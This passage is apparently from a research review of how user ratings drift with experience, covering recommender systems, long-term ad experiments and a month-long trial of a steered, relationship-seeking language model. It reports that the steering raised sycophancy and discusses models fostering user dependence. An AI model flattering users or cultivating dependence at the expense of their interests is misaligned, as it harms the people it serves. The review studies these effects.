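Their model places every review at one of five levels of experience and fits a separate recommender system to each level. A reviewer can stay at a level or move up, but never down. Some people start at the top level, and others never reach it. To fit the model, the researchers alternated between estimating the five recommender systems from the current levels and moving each person's reviews to the levels that gave the smallest prediction errors without going backwards. They modeled individual histories only for people with at least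 50 ratings and treated everyone else as a single group.

On people's most recent reviews, the model's squared error was 14% lower on average than that of a standard recommender system that ignored time. It was 10% lower than that of the best competing model, which divided the calendar into the same stages for everyone. On randomly chosen reviews, the error was 17% and 13% lower, respectively.

This is limited evidence that individual reviewers change over time. McAuley and Leskovec also tried a simpler model that divided each person's history into equal stages, and it predicted no better overall than one that divided the calendar into equal stages. The large gains came only when the model could assign each person's level, including placing some people at the top level from their first review. Part of the gain may therefore reflect lasting differences between reviewers. McAuley and Leskovec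 interpreted the levels as "experience" but had no independent test of anyone's expertise.

McAuley and Leskovec call reviewers at the top level experts and those at the bottom beginners. On RateBeer, the two groups' ratings of a beer differed by up to half a star in either direction. Experts rated almost all strong ales higher than beginners did, and almost all lagers lower. In most of the collections, experts also gave the best-rated products higher ratings than beginners did and the worst-rated ones lower ratings, though wine showed no such pattern. Experts agreed with one another about the same product more closely than beginners did.

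Even so, experts and beginners gave nearly the same rating on average. Moe and Schweidel found that frequent reviewers were more critical, so posting often may affect ratings differently from being experienced in this sense.

An unchanged average can hide a change that matters to a reward model. Suppose a beginner gives a strong ale 3.8 stars and a lager 3.4, and after years of tasting gives them 4.1 and 3.1. The average stays at 3.6, but the gap between the two beers grows from 0.4 to 1.0. The drinker would now choose the ale over the lager more reliably, and a reward model trained on such choices would learn a larger difference in score. McAuley and Leskovec found hardly any products that beginners disliked and experts liked, or vice versa, so experience seems to strengthen shared preferences more often than it reverses them.

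McAuley and Leskovec compared reviewers who had left, meaning they had posted no review for six months, with those who stayed, over their first 10 reviews and again over their first 100. Both groups started at about the same level, but those who later left rose more slowly, and the difference was visible after only a few reviews. Records of long-standing reviewers therefore probably overstate how much a typical newcomer would change.

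### Ratings that follow a displayed score

The predicted ratings that many recommender systems display can also shift a person's own ratings. A prediction can act as an anchor, a starting value from which people adjust too little when they make their own judgment.

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, ran three laboratory experiments to test whether seeing a predicted rating changes the rating a person gives. In the first, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before the episode, some of them saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The average rating was 3.48 stars among people who saw the high prediction, 2.78 among those who saw the low one, and 3.22 among those who saw none. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard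 deviations.

The effect was just as strong when people saw the prediction after the episode, so the prediction probably influenced how they answered rather than how much they enjoyed watching. When the researchers described the recommender system as at an early stage of development, which gave people less reason to trust the prediction, the effect size dropped to 0.16, indistinguishable from no effect.

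The second experiment used real predictions, based on 197 people's ratings of other programmes. The researchers raised or lowered some of these predictions by 1.5 stars, which produced an effect size of 0.53. In the third, 61 people rated jokes next to predictions that the researchers had shifted by different amounts. Ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on average for each star of shift, although individuals varied widely.

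Anchoring can make repeat users rate differently from first-time users even if their tastes are identical. A recommender system can make a personal prediction only for someone who has already rated a few things, so repeat users see more such predictions and may move their ratings towards them. The predictions then look more accurate than they are. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) describes correcting the ratings afterwards by algorithm as very problematic, probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items, and recommends preventing it when the ratings are collected.

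### How Google measured learning by users

Records of past ratings can't fully separate the effect of experience from differences in who acquires it, but a company can randomly choose who gains experience with a particular change. Google did this with advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured ad blindness, in which people learn to ignore ads, and its opposite, ad sightedness.

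To measure the slow effect of learning, the Google team designed its experiment so that everyone saw the same thing at the moment of measurement. If one group simply saw more ads for several months, a shrinking difference in clicks between it and a comparison group could reflect learning, but it could also reflect the season or other updates to the search engine, which change the immediate effect of extra ads. These variations can easily exceed the effect of learning, and the team found it practically impossible to adjust for them with statistics.

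| Group | Before | During the treatment | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Old settings | Old settings | Old settings |
| Long exposure | Old settings | New settings | Old settings |
| Fresh each day | Old settings | New settings, for one day | Old settings |

The post-period design uses only the first two groups. First, both see the old settings, so researchers can check that the groups behave alike. The long-exposure group then sees the new settings, often for months. Finally, both groups see the old settings again. Since they now see identical ads, any remaining difference in their clicks must come from what the long-exposure group learned. The disadvantage is that researchers have to wait until the treatment ends to get the result.

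The cookie-cookie-day design adds the third group so that the researchers can measure learning while the experiment is running. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser, and Google used cookies to stand for users. Each day, the researchers draw a new random set from a large pool of cookies that otherwise receive the old settings, and show those users the new settings for that day only. On a given day, the long-exposure group and the fresh group see the same ads, but only the long-exposure group has had time to get used to them. If the long-exposure group clicked on 2.7% of ads on day 60 and the fresh group on 3.0%, learning would have reduced clicks by 10%.

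Hohnhold and his co-authors tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, and curves with a common learning rate fitted all ten changes reasonably well. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), people learned to ignore ads or pay attention to them depending on the relevance of the ads they had already seen or clicked and the quality of the pages those ads led to. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years and found that this was good for both users and the business.

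This is strong evidence that experience with a product changes people's behaviour, because random assignment rules out selection at the start. However, it concerns clicks rather than ratings. The measurements also describe whole groups, so a small change in everyone would look the same as a large change in a few people. People who delete their cookies can also move between groups without the researchers noticing.

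### Microsoft's estimate of novelty and primacy

Google's design requires many extra groups, so a company that runs a thousand experiments a month can't use it for all of them. In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) developed a method for Microsoft that needs only an ordinary A/B test. They distinguish the novelty effect from what they call primacy, in which people use a feature more as they get used to it.

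A novelty effect can come from confusion as well as enthusiasm. In one of the researchers' examples, Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com homepage with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. The gain on the button then shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe that people kept clicking because they expected their usual email page, and perhaps tried the neighbouring button to see whether it still worked. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying users.

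To estimate how much users have learned by period t, Sadeghi and colleagues calculate

δ_t = (T_t − T_1) − (C_t − C_1)

T is the average for the group with the new version, and C is the average for the group with the old one. Suppose the new-version group averages 12 clicks in the first week and 10.5 in the fourth, while the old-version group averages 10 and then 9.5. Clicks fell by 1.5 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, so δ is −1, meaning the new version's advantage shrank from 2 clicks to 1. Subtracting the old-version group's change removes the effect of anything that changed clicks equally in both groups, such as a holiday.

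The method cannot separate learning from anything else that changes the new version's effect over time. If a new button is more useful at weekends, for example, a test that starts on a Friday may appear to show a novelty effect. Google's design avoids this problem because it compares two groups that see the same version on the same day. Sadeghi and colleagues think large distortions of this kind are rare, and they recommend running the test longer or repeating it at another time.

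*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm that found many novelty effects, mostly in experiments whose designers had not expected any. These effects were most common after large redesigns, after changes to notifications, and in recommendation systems with a limited supply of items.

### People who leave during the experiment

In an A/B test, random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If the new version drives some people away, those who remain are no longer comparable with the people in the other group. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a streaming service that places ads between programmes.

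They estimate two quantities from the same test: the eventual effect on people who are still using the service, and the change in the total clicks an average user makes before leaving. The total falls if people leave sooner. In simulations where ads attracted clicks at first but also drove people away, an ordinary one-week test showed a gain of 0.32. The estimated long-term effect on remaining users was only 0.02, which made the ads look harmless, but the estimated change in total clicks was −0.70.

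Simionato and colleagues also compare people who joined the test on different days and combine all the available comparisons, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In their simulations, this method's margin of uncertainty was half as wide as the Google method's and about a third as wide as the Microsoft method's. Sadeghi and colleagues had found the Microsoft method, which is their own, more precise than Google's. The order probably reversed because users in the newer simulations joined throughout the test, and the Microsoft method, as Simionato and colleagues applied it, used only those present from the beginning.

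The newer work added artificial effects to two weeks of real click records and didn't examine ratings, so it doesn't alter the older findings about how people's ratings drift. But it shows that an accurate estimate of drift among remaining users can still mislead a company that doesn't also report how many people left.

### What should carry over to chatbots

Koren could separate a person's standards from a film's merits because many other people had rated the same film. A chatbot writes most replies for one person, who rates each at most once. A low score could mean a poor reply, a stricter user or a bad day, and a single rating cannot show which. His model therefore needs changes to describe chatbot ratings. A company could replace the term for each film with a term for something many replies share, such as the type of task and the version of the assistant, or it could ask many people to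 rate the same replies.

Ratings of AI assistants should also swing from day to day, since these swings seem to come mainly from the person rather than the film. To measure drift, a company would need each person's ratings from several days early in their use and from several days much later. The warning from 2004 applies even more to assistants, because developers change an assistant's behaviour much more often than Netflix changed its stars.

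The findings on experience should carry over to tasks where people discover whether a reply was good. A programmer who has run a chatbot's code many times may learn to spot faults that a newcomer would miss, and so choose a different reply from the same pair. Beer reviewers taste every beer they rate, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never find out that the answer was wrong. Long use would then do little to improve their judgment, though it might still make them more trusting.

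The size of the anchoring effect shouldn't carry over to chatbots, because they don't normally display a predicted rating beside a reply. Users may well judge a reply against earlier ones, but the experiments with displayed scores didn't measure that.

Ad blindness is a poor guide to how people rate whole replies, because users request each reply and usually need what is in it, whereas they didn't ask for Google's ads. But people could learn to ignore features that recur across conversations, such as compliments, stock phrases and offers of further help, even when the rest of each reply is new.

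Google's experimental designs should apply to AI models better than its results do. A company could give one group a new model for three months, give a fresh group the same model for a single day, and ask both groups to rate it that day. People would be easier to track by account than by cookie, but the company would have to switch off the assistant's memory during the test. The post-period design would be harder to interpret, because people who return to an old model may rate it lower just because they miss the new one.

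Such an experiment would measure how people respond to long exposure to a particular model. It could show that three months with a warmer assistant makes people rate warmth more highly. It couldn't measure the part of the gap between repeat and first-time users that comes from who chooses to stay.

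## Habituation: appeal that fades while attachment grows

In 2025, researchers randomly gave about 2,000 people a warmer or colder version of the same model and asked for ratings after each of 20 weekday conversations. People found the warmer versions much more engaging at first, but more than half of that difference disappeared within a month, even though participants became sadder about their conversations ending. Psychologists have several explanations for changes like these, and each implies a different pattern in the ratings a company would collect.

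### What repetition does to pleasure and desire

*Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the standard definition of habituation from *Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009). The definition excludes responses that weaken because of tired muscles or dulled senses. For example, someone who has habituated to a clock's chime can still hear it and is able to look up, but has learned to ignore it.

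Thompson and Spencer listed the typical features of habituation in 1966. According to the summary in Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, the response to a repeated stimulus usually falls steeply at first and then levels off, following a negative exponential curve. It recovers if the stimulus stops for a while and fades faster when the stimulus comes more often. *Learning in Plants* adds that habituation to one stimulus carries over to similar ones, and that a strong new stimulus can bring the old response back.

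Suppose that a person's enjoyment of an assistant's jokes starts at 80 out of 100 and falls towards 60, closing a fifth of the remaining gap after each session. It would be about 67 after five sessions, 62 after ten and barely above 60 after 20. First-time users would then differ more from people with two weeks' experience than people with two weeks' experience would differ from those with a year's. A long break from the assistant or a new personality for it should restore some of the enjoyment.

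Habituation can weaken any response, including a startle or a change in heart rate. The consumer researchers Jeff Galak and Joseph Redden call a decline in pleasure hedonic decline, as when people enjoy a song less after hearing it many times. But the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1968 that people come to like unfamiliar things more just by encountering them repeatedly, which he called the mere exposure effect. In 2017 Montoya and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on this effect and found that liking rises at first but can fall with further repetition. A newcomer who finds an assistant's manner odd might therefore come to like it before tiring of it.

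None of these ideas explains why someone might keep returning to a thing they enjoy less. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. Much of their early evidence came from rats. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the brain's reward areas no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they licked their lips as normal when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, which suggests that they still liked the taste.

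Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use can make the wanting system more sensitive in vulnerable people without making them like the drug more. Their theory doesn't require liking to fall, and they say there is little evidence that it usually does in addiction. In one study they describe, people who developed alcohol use disorder over ten years wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

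An older account, opponent-process theory, also predicts that pleasure and desire will diverge. It assumes that each pleasant experience triggers an unpleasant counter-reaction that grows stronger with repetition. Pleasure then weakens, stopping becomes more distressing, and people return mainly to relieve the distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve such distress but doubt that this is the main cause of addiction, because people often relapse long after withdrawal has passed.

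| Process | Ratings of pleasure as use continues | Desire to return |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation and hedonic decline | Fall quickly, then level off; recover after a break or a change | No separate prediction |
| Mere exposure | Rise at first, then may fall | No separate prediction |
| Sensitized wanting | May fall or stay the same | Rises |
| Opponent process | Fall | Rises, to relieve the distress of stopping |

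Ratings of how enjoyable a chatbot is mainly measure liking. Return visits come closer to measuring wanting, although people also return because they need something done. If liking and wanting diverge, explicit and implicit feedback from the same repeat users could push a model in opposite directions.

### How the trial set the model's warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines relationship-seeking, which is model behaviour aimed at building a personal bond, such as displaying emotion, making claims about the model's own life or showing investment in the user. The researchers used a steering vector to vary this behaviour in small, reliable steps, because written instructions to be friendly are imprecise and a user can undo them by asking for a different tone.

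A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer whenever the model writes:

steered activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. A positive λ makes the model more relationship-seeking, a negative λ makes it more distant, and at 0 it behaves as usual.

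To find v, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of conversations with relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of each reply. They left Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, unchanged and adjusted only v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

The researchers then simulated users who asked the model partway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to "act more like a tool". With strong steering, the model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The scores of models given only written instructions dropped by about four points. In a separate check, 297 people perceived steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and the replies remained coherent.

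The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a λ of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. The main trial used only values from −1 to 1, but its warmer versions were probably more sycophantic too, so the trial cannot separate the effect of warmth on people from that of sycophancy.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults whose age, gender and race matched the census. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each person was randomly assigned one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month and talked with the model at that dose for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed emotional and personal topics, and half debated UK policy. For half of the participants, the model remembered earlier conversations. After each session, participants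 rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was from 0 to 100.

Everyone followed the same schedule, so nobody could become a heavy user by choice, as participants could in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Payment also kept most people in the study. About 91% of those who had a first conversation reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions. Because few people left, changes in the average rating should mostly reflect changes in individual people's ratings.

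In a second study, Kirk and colleagues gave 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. They randomly assigned the versions within each study, but not whether people had one session or 20.

### The gap closed from both sides

Over the whole month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. The lead in engagement fell by 62%, from about 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

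Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Between the first session and the twentieth, that is a loss of 3.2 points and a gain of 3.6, so slightly more than half of the narrowing in the gap came from higher ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions. Hedonic decline can explain the loss and mere exposure the gain.

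Helpfulness ratings followed a different pattern. They differed by only 0.2 points between the two kinds of model, and that difference did not change reliably over the month. General boredom with the study can't explain the engagement results, because it would have lowered ratings of the colder versions too.

It is less clear that people habituated in the strict sense. If they did, their ratings should have been slightly higher on Mondays, after the weekend break, but Kirk and colleagues fitted a straight line to each person's ratings, which would hide any rebound. They also kept each person on one version, so they couldn't test whether a new manner would revive interest. Thompson and Spencer's list includes faster habituation to weaker stimuli, but in this trial engagement fell more at higher doses of relationship-seeking.

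Participants may also have changed how they used the scale. After several weeks with one version, a person may come to see its manner as normal and rate it closer to the middle, yet still prefer the warmer version as strongly as before when shown both. The 297 people in the earlier check compared several versions side by side, but only in one sitting. Having participants make this comparison at the end of the month would have shown whether their preferences had changed.

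Emotional conversations lost their appeal in a similar way. In the first session, people found them 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session. At that rate, emotional conversations would have been about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth session. Over the month, people also rated them 4.3 points less helpful. A conversation's topic can therefore produce the same early enthusiasm as the model's manner, so a company comparing first-time with repeat users needs to account for both.

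Memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on any of these ratings, even though participants noticed it. When asked whether the model seemed to remember them, they gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. Memory is therefore a less likely cause of differences in how repeat users rate an assistant, at least over a month of short conversations.

### What a first rating misses

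A developer who collected ratings only from first sessions would have overestimated how much participants preferred the warmer versions a month later. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies often train models on preferences people express in single interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing.

This change, unlike a general decline in how much users like an assistant, should also affect choices between two replies, because ratings of the warmer and colder versions moved in opposite directions. If first-time users choose the warmer of two replies 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model scores it about 0.41 points higher. If that gap shrank by 62%, repeat users would choose the warmer reply only 54% of the time. A reward model trained on first-time users' choices would still apply the larger gap.

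The calculation assumes that choices between replies change in proportion to ratings. The trial did not test this because each participant rated only one version. If the assumption is roughly right, explicit feedback from repeat users would favor relationship-seeking less than feedback from first-time users would. Training on more feedback from repeat users would then make models somewhat less relationship-seeking, contrary to the fear that these users' ratings push models towards fostering dependence.

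On a live product, selection could reverse this if people who enjoy a warm manner are more likely to stay. In Kirk and colleagues' survey before the trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and heavy AI users were about 11 times as likely to have done so as others. Heavy users' feedback on how warm an assistant should be may therefore be unrepresentative.

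The warmer versions were still about 4 points ahead in the last session. If the linear trends had continued, the lead would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but habituation usually slows down, so a smaller lead might have lasted much longer. In some other chatbot studies, ratings held steady or rose with use.

Engagement was highest at a moderate relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and lower at the full dose of 1, where displays of emotion and claims of personal experience may have seemed false or excessive. Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to score relationship-seeking in the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Scores rose by nearly one point per year on a ten-point scale, and the typical 2025 model matched a dose of 0.28, not far below the most appealing level.

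The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may explain this trend. The decline in their own ratings fits that explanation, but the trend could also come from developers' deliberate choices about an assistant's personality. The analysis did not compare models trained on different kinds of feedback, so it can't establish the cause.

### Sadness at the end of each week

Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement that they were sad their conversations were over for the week. Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. On average, ratings were 6.0 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

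Separation distress rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions. It rose faster as the dose (λ) increased, by an extra 0.61 points per week for each unit. Between the first Friday and the fourth, it would rise about 3.7 points more with the most relationship-seeking version than with the most distant one. This difference is small, and it only narrowly reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

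Most of the overall rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. On the first three Fridays, a statement about being sad that conversations were finished referred to a weekend's break, but on the fourth it referred to a permanent end. The increase may therefore reflect sadness at a goodbye more than attachment that grew steadily over the month.

Kirk and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this was like a healthy friendship, in which the initial excitement may also fade as attachment deepens. Ratings of how understood by the model and connected to it participants felt fell by 1.7 points per week, and they fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The ratings were still 10.3 points higher on average with those versions.

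Relationship-seeking also raised reliance by 2.7 points and willingness to share personal thoughts by 2.5 points. The reliance measure combined using the model's information or advice with wishing to discuss problems with it between sessions. Participants' view of the model shifted much more, moving 14.5 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. That difference was present after the first week and did not grow reliably, so some effects of a model's manner appear after little exposure.

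After a month with relationship-seeking AI, people also expressed more interest in future AI companionship, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their initial interest. In the single-session study, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on this interest a month later. Repeated exposure may explain the difference, but so may timing, because the month-long group answered immediately after its final conversations.

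### Who stayed to say goodbye

As a behavioural measure, Kirk and colleagues also told participants at the end of the trial that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time but earned no extra pay. The 44% who chose to say goodbye had an average separation distress of 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left.

Relationship-seeking did not clearly increase goodbyes overall, because people with the most distant version also said goodbye often, many of them perhaps out of politeness or curiosity. Of those who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

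The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. If 44% said goodbye after a month, that implies about 28% did after one session. The month may have made people more attached, but the difference could also come partly from who took part, since people who agree to 20 conversations and complete them may be more interested in AI, or more conscientious, than people who sign up for one. Randomly assigning people to one session or 20 would have separated these explanations.

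### One more case in every 23 people

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting diverge sharply. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for liking (ratings of likeability and engagement) and one for wanting (separation distress), and recorded whether each rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

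The researchers see signals of dependency formation in the 23.0% of participants who wanted the model more while liking it less. That percentage is of everyone in the trial, including people who talked about government policy with the most distant version of the model. Participants were counted even if their slope for liking was only slightly negative and their slope for wanting only slightly positive.

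This group is smaller than it would be if liking and wanting were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two trends were independent, 28% of participants would show both, but only 23.0% did. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together in this trial. The jump in sadness in the last week also pushed wanting trends upwards, and its effect was considerable because each trend was based on at most four weekly answers.

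The comparison between versions is more informative, because the last week affected everyone. Relationship-seeking raised the odds of falling in this group by 28%. Kirk and colleagues express the result as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must be exposed for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

They estimated that relationship-seeking versions led one additional person in every 23 to show the pattern, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the rise in odds, this implies that about 25% of people with relationship-seeking versions showed it, compared with about 21% of those with relationship-avoiding versions. Most people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking version would therefore probably have shown it with a relationship-avoiding one too.

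Emotional topics had a similar effect to relationship-seeking. When the researchers compared people who had both with people who had neither, the number needed to harm fell to 11, with implied shares of about 27% and 18%. Someone who discusses personal problems with a warm assistant resembles the first group, so this comparison may be closer to real companionship than the overall result.

The researchers tested only for an increase, using one-sided tests. The probability of seeing an effect at least as large by chance was 0.025 for relationship-seeking alone, which would be about 0.05 in an ordinary two-sided test. For relationship-seeking combined with emotional topics, the probability was 0.002, so the evidence for a combined effect is considerably stronger.

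### Whether this amounts to dependence

A user is dependent on a system if its benefits to them don't explain their need for it. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting psychological benefit from relationship-seeking. After a month, questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being showed no detectable difference between users of the warmer and colder versions. The warmer versions improved people's mood slightly, by 2.5 points, immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month.

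People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group did no worse and the policy group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time from something more beneficial without causing direct harm, though this again relies on comparing two groups that were not randomly assigned.

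Participants could still have had reason to miss the conversations, even without a benefit to their well-being. They rated the model's help about as highly as before, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. Some sadness at losing a useful or pleasant daily activity would be normal. The results would be more worrying if people had kept returning even though it harmed them, but the trial could not show this because the researchers set the schedule and paid for attendance.

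Separation distress is also an imperfect measure of wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, which is an urge to seek something, often triggered by cues, that people may not notice. In one of their examples, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Sadness when something ends is closer to the withdrawal distress in opponent-process theory. A better measure of wanting a chatbot would be how often people open it without being paid or reminded to, especially when they say they no longer enjoy it.

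Brain scans of people with gambling problems, binge eating or compulsive sexual behaviour have led Robinson and Berridge to accept that wanting can become sensitized without drugs. But their account applies to vulnerable people. Fewer than half of those who try heroin become addicted, for example. A trial of the general population will include few vulnerable people, so a chatbot could have a small average effect and still seriously affect a few people, which the trial was not designed to measure.

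The choice of model limits how far the results apply. Kirk and colleagues needed access to the model's internal activations, so they used an open model much smaller than the leading ones of the time. Today's assistants are far more capable and can hold longer, more varied conversations, so people might tire of them more slowly, or become more attached because the help is better. A month of ten-minute sessions is also weak evidence about someone who talks to an assistant for hours every day.

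Other research doesn't settle whether chatbots cause dependence. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 51 publications on AI dependence and related ideas, 22 of which reported original data. Yan rated the evidence as moderate in six of those 22 and weaker in the other 16. Yan didn't keep a full record of the searches and selected and graded the studies alone, so another reviewer might have graded some of them differently.

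Researchers also mean different things by "problematic AI use". *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 review, found that some studies treat it as an addiction, in which people find it hard to stop, while others focus on emotional attachment, such as feeling incomplete without access to the system. A questionnaire that combines the two could give the same score to a programmer who relies on an assistant for work and to someone who is distressed without its company. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept.

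In psychology, attachment has a narrower meaning than missing something when it is gone. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a 2026 review of research on companion AI, describes it as an innate search for closeness to a figure who offers safety in distress and a secure base. The review concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder. Kirk and colleagues' measures of sadness, reliance and feeling understood overlap with this kind of attachment, but they don't show that participants treated the model as a source of safety.

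Even a strong attachment isn't necessarily harmful. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes that researchers look for people who cannot adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends, and whose distress continues or interferes with daily life. Kirk and colleagues took their last measurements on the day the conversations ended, so they could not distinguish brief sadness from distress that lasted for weeks.

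## Chatbot ratings that hold steady or rise with use

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warmer versions of the assistant less engaging over time, but their ratings of its helpfulness barely changed. In three other studies, people rated a chatbot or an AI writing tool as more useful after using it repeatedly. None of the three compared these repeat users with first-time users of the same system, which makes the rise in ratings hard to explain.

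### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether people respond differently over time to a chatbot that has more information about them. They randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a language model to talk with about relationships, for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The control version had no information from earlier sessions, the memory version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and the survey version received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about the person's life, personality and values.

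Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and dropout did not differ reliably between versions. The analysis covers 992 of them.

After each session, participants rated how useful the chatbot was. Their ratings rose by 0.14 points per session, or 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12), for a total rise of about half a standard deviation from the first session to the fifth. Akbulut and colleagues used the standard deviation of a person's ratings around their own trend. The usual standard deviation also includes differences between people, so using it would give a smaller effect.

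Memory did not reliably speed up the rise. Compared with the control version, the memory version's usefulness ratings rose 0.04 points per session faster and the survey version's rose 0.02 points faster, but either difference could easily be chance. People came to find the chatbot more useful even when it had learned nothing about them. Five days is too short to show how a year of stored conversations might affect the ratings.

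Participants also rated the chatbot as more competent with each session and felt closer to it, but their ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed flat. If people had simply become more generous with practice, the appropriateness ratings should have risen too, unless they were already near the top of the scale.

The participants also became more willing to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale (d = 0.08). People with either personalised version started 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may put people off if it seems to know them too soon. But the memory version had nothing to remember in the first session, and the researchers acknowledge that its instructions on how to personalise replies may have caused the difference. Willingness rose faster with the survey version than with the control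 version, closing about half of the gap by the fifth day.

The main weakness is that the topic changed every day. According to the published list, the first topic was a blueprint for a healthy relationship, and the fifth was a plan for a difficult conversation the participant needed to have. If everyone took the topics in that order, the later sessions may have seemed more useful because they were more practical. Giving each person the topics in a random order would have separated the effect of the topics from the effect of repeated use. Participants also rated how much they liked the chatbot only at the end, so the trial can't show whether enjoyment rose as well.

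### Shorter messages and higher ratings

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) built PAIR, a companion for emotional support, and let users choose many of the topics and times. A user describes something that has happened, PAIR estimates how they feel, and a short conversation follows that usually ends with a suggestion. The researchers recruited 24 adults in the United States, five of whom withdrew. The other 19 completed 1,093 sessions in 14 days, and most sessions took under three minutes.

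PAIR's average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. Over the same period, people's opening descriptions shrank from about 70 characters to 49, although they used PAIR as often as before. There was no reliable trend in their ratings of how well it understood them, how feasible its suggestions were or how willing they were to follow those suggestions.

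Interviews suggest two reasons for the shorter messages. One participant kept opening messages short because they had learned that PAIR would ask follow-up questions. Another stopped sharing much after receiving repetitive advice. A company that treated message length as implicit feedback would conclude that both were losing interest, which was true only of the second.

PAIR itself also changed during the study. After each evening session, a language model updated a summary of the user's concerns, corrections and experiences with earlier suggestions. PAIR used this summary in later conversations, so its replies may have improved. There is some evidence against a large improvement. PAIR's estimates of how pleasant or unpleasant people felt did not become reliably more accurate, and 12 of the 19 participants said it forgot things they had told it. The study had no comparison group using PAIR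 without the memory, which would have shown whether the summaries improved its replies.

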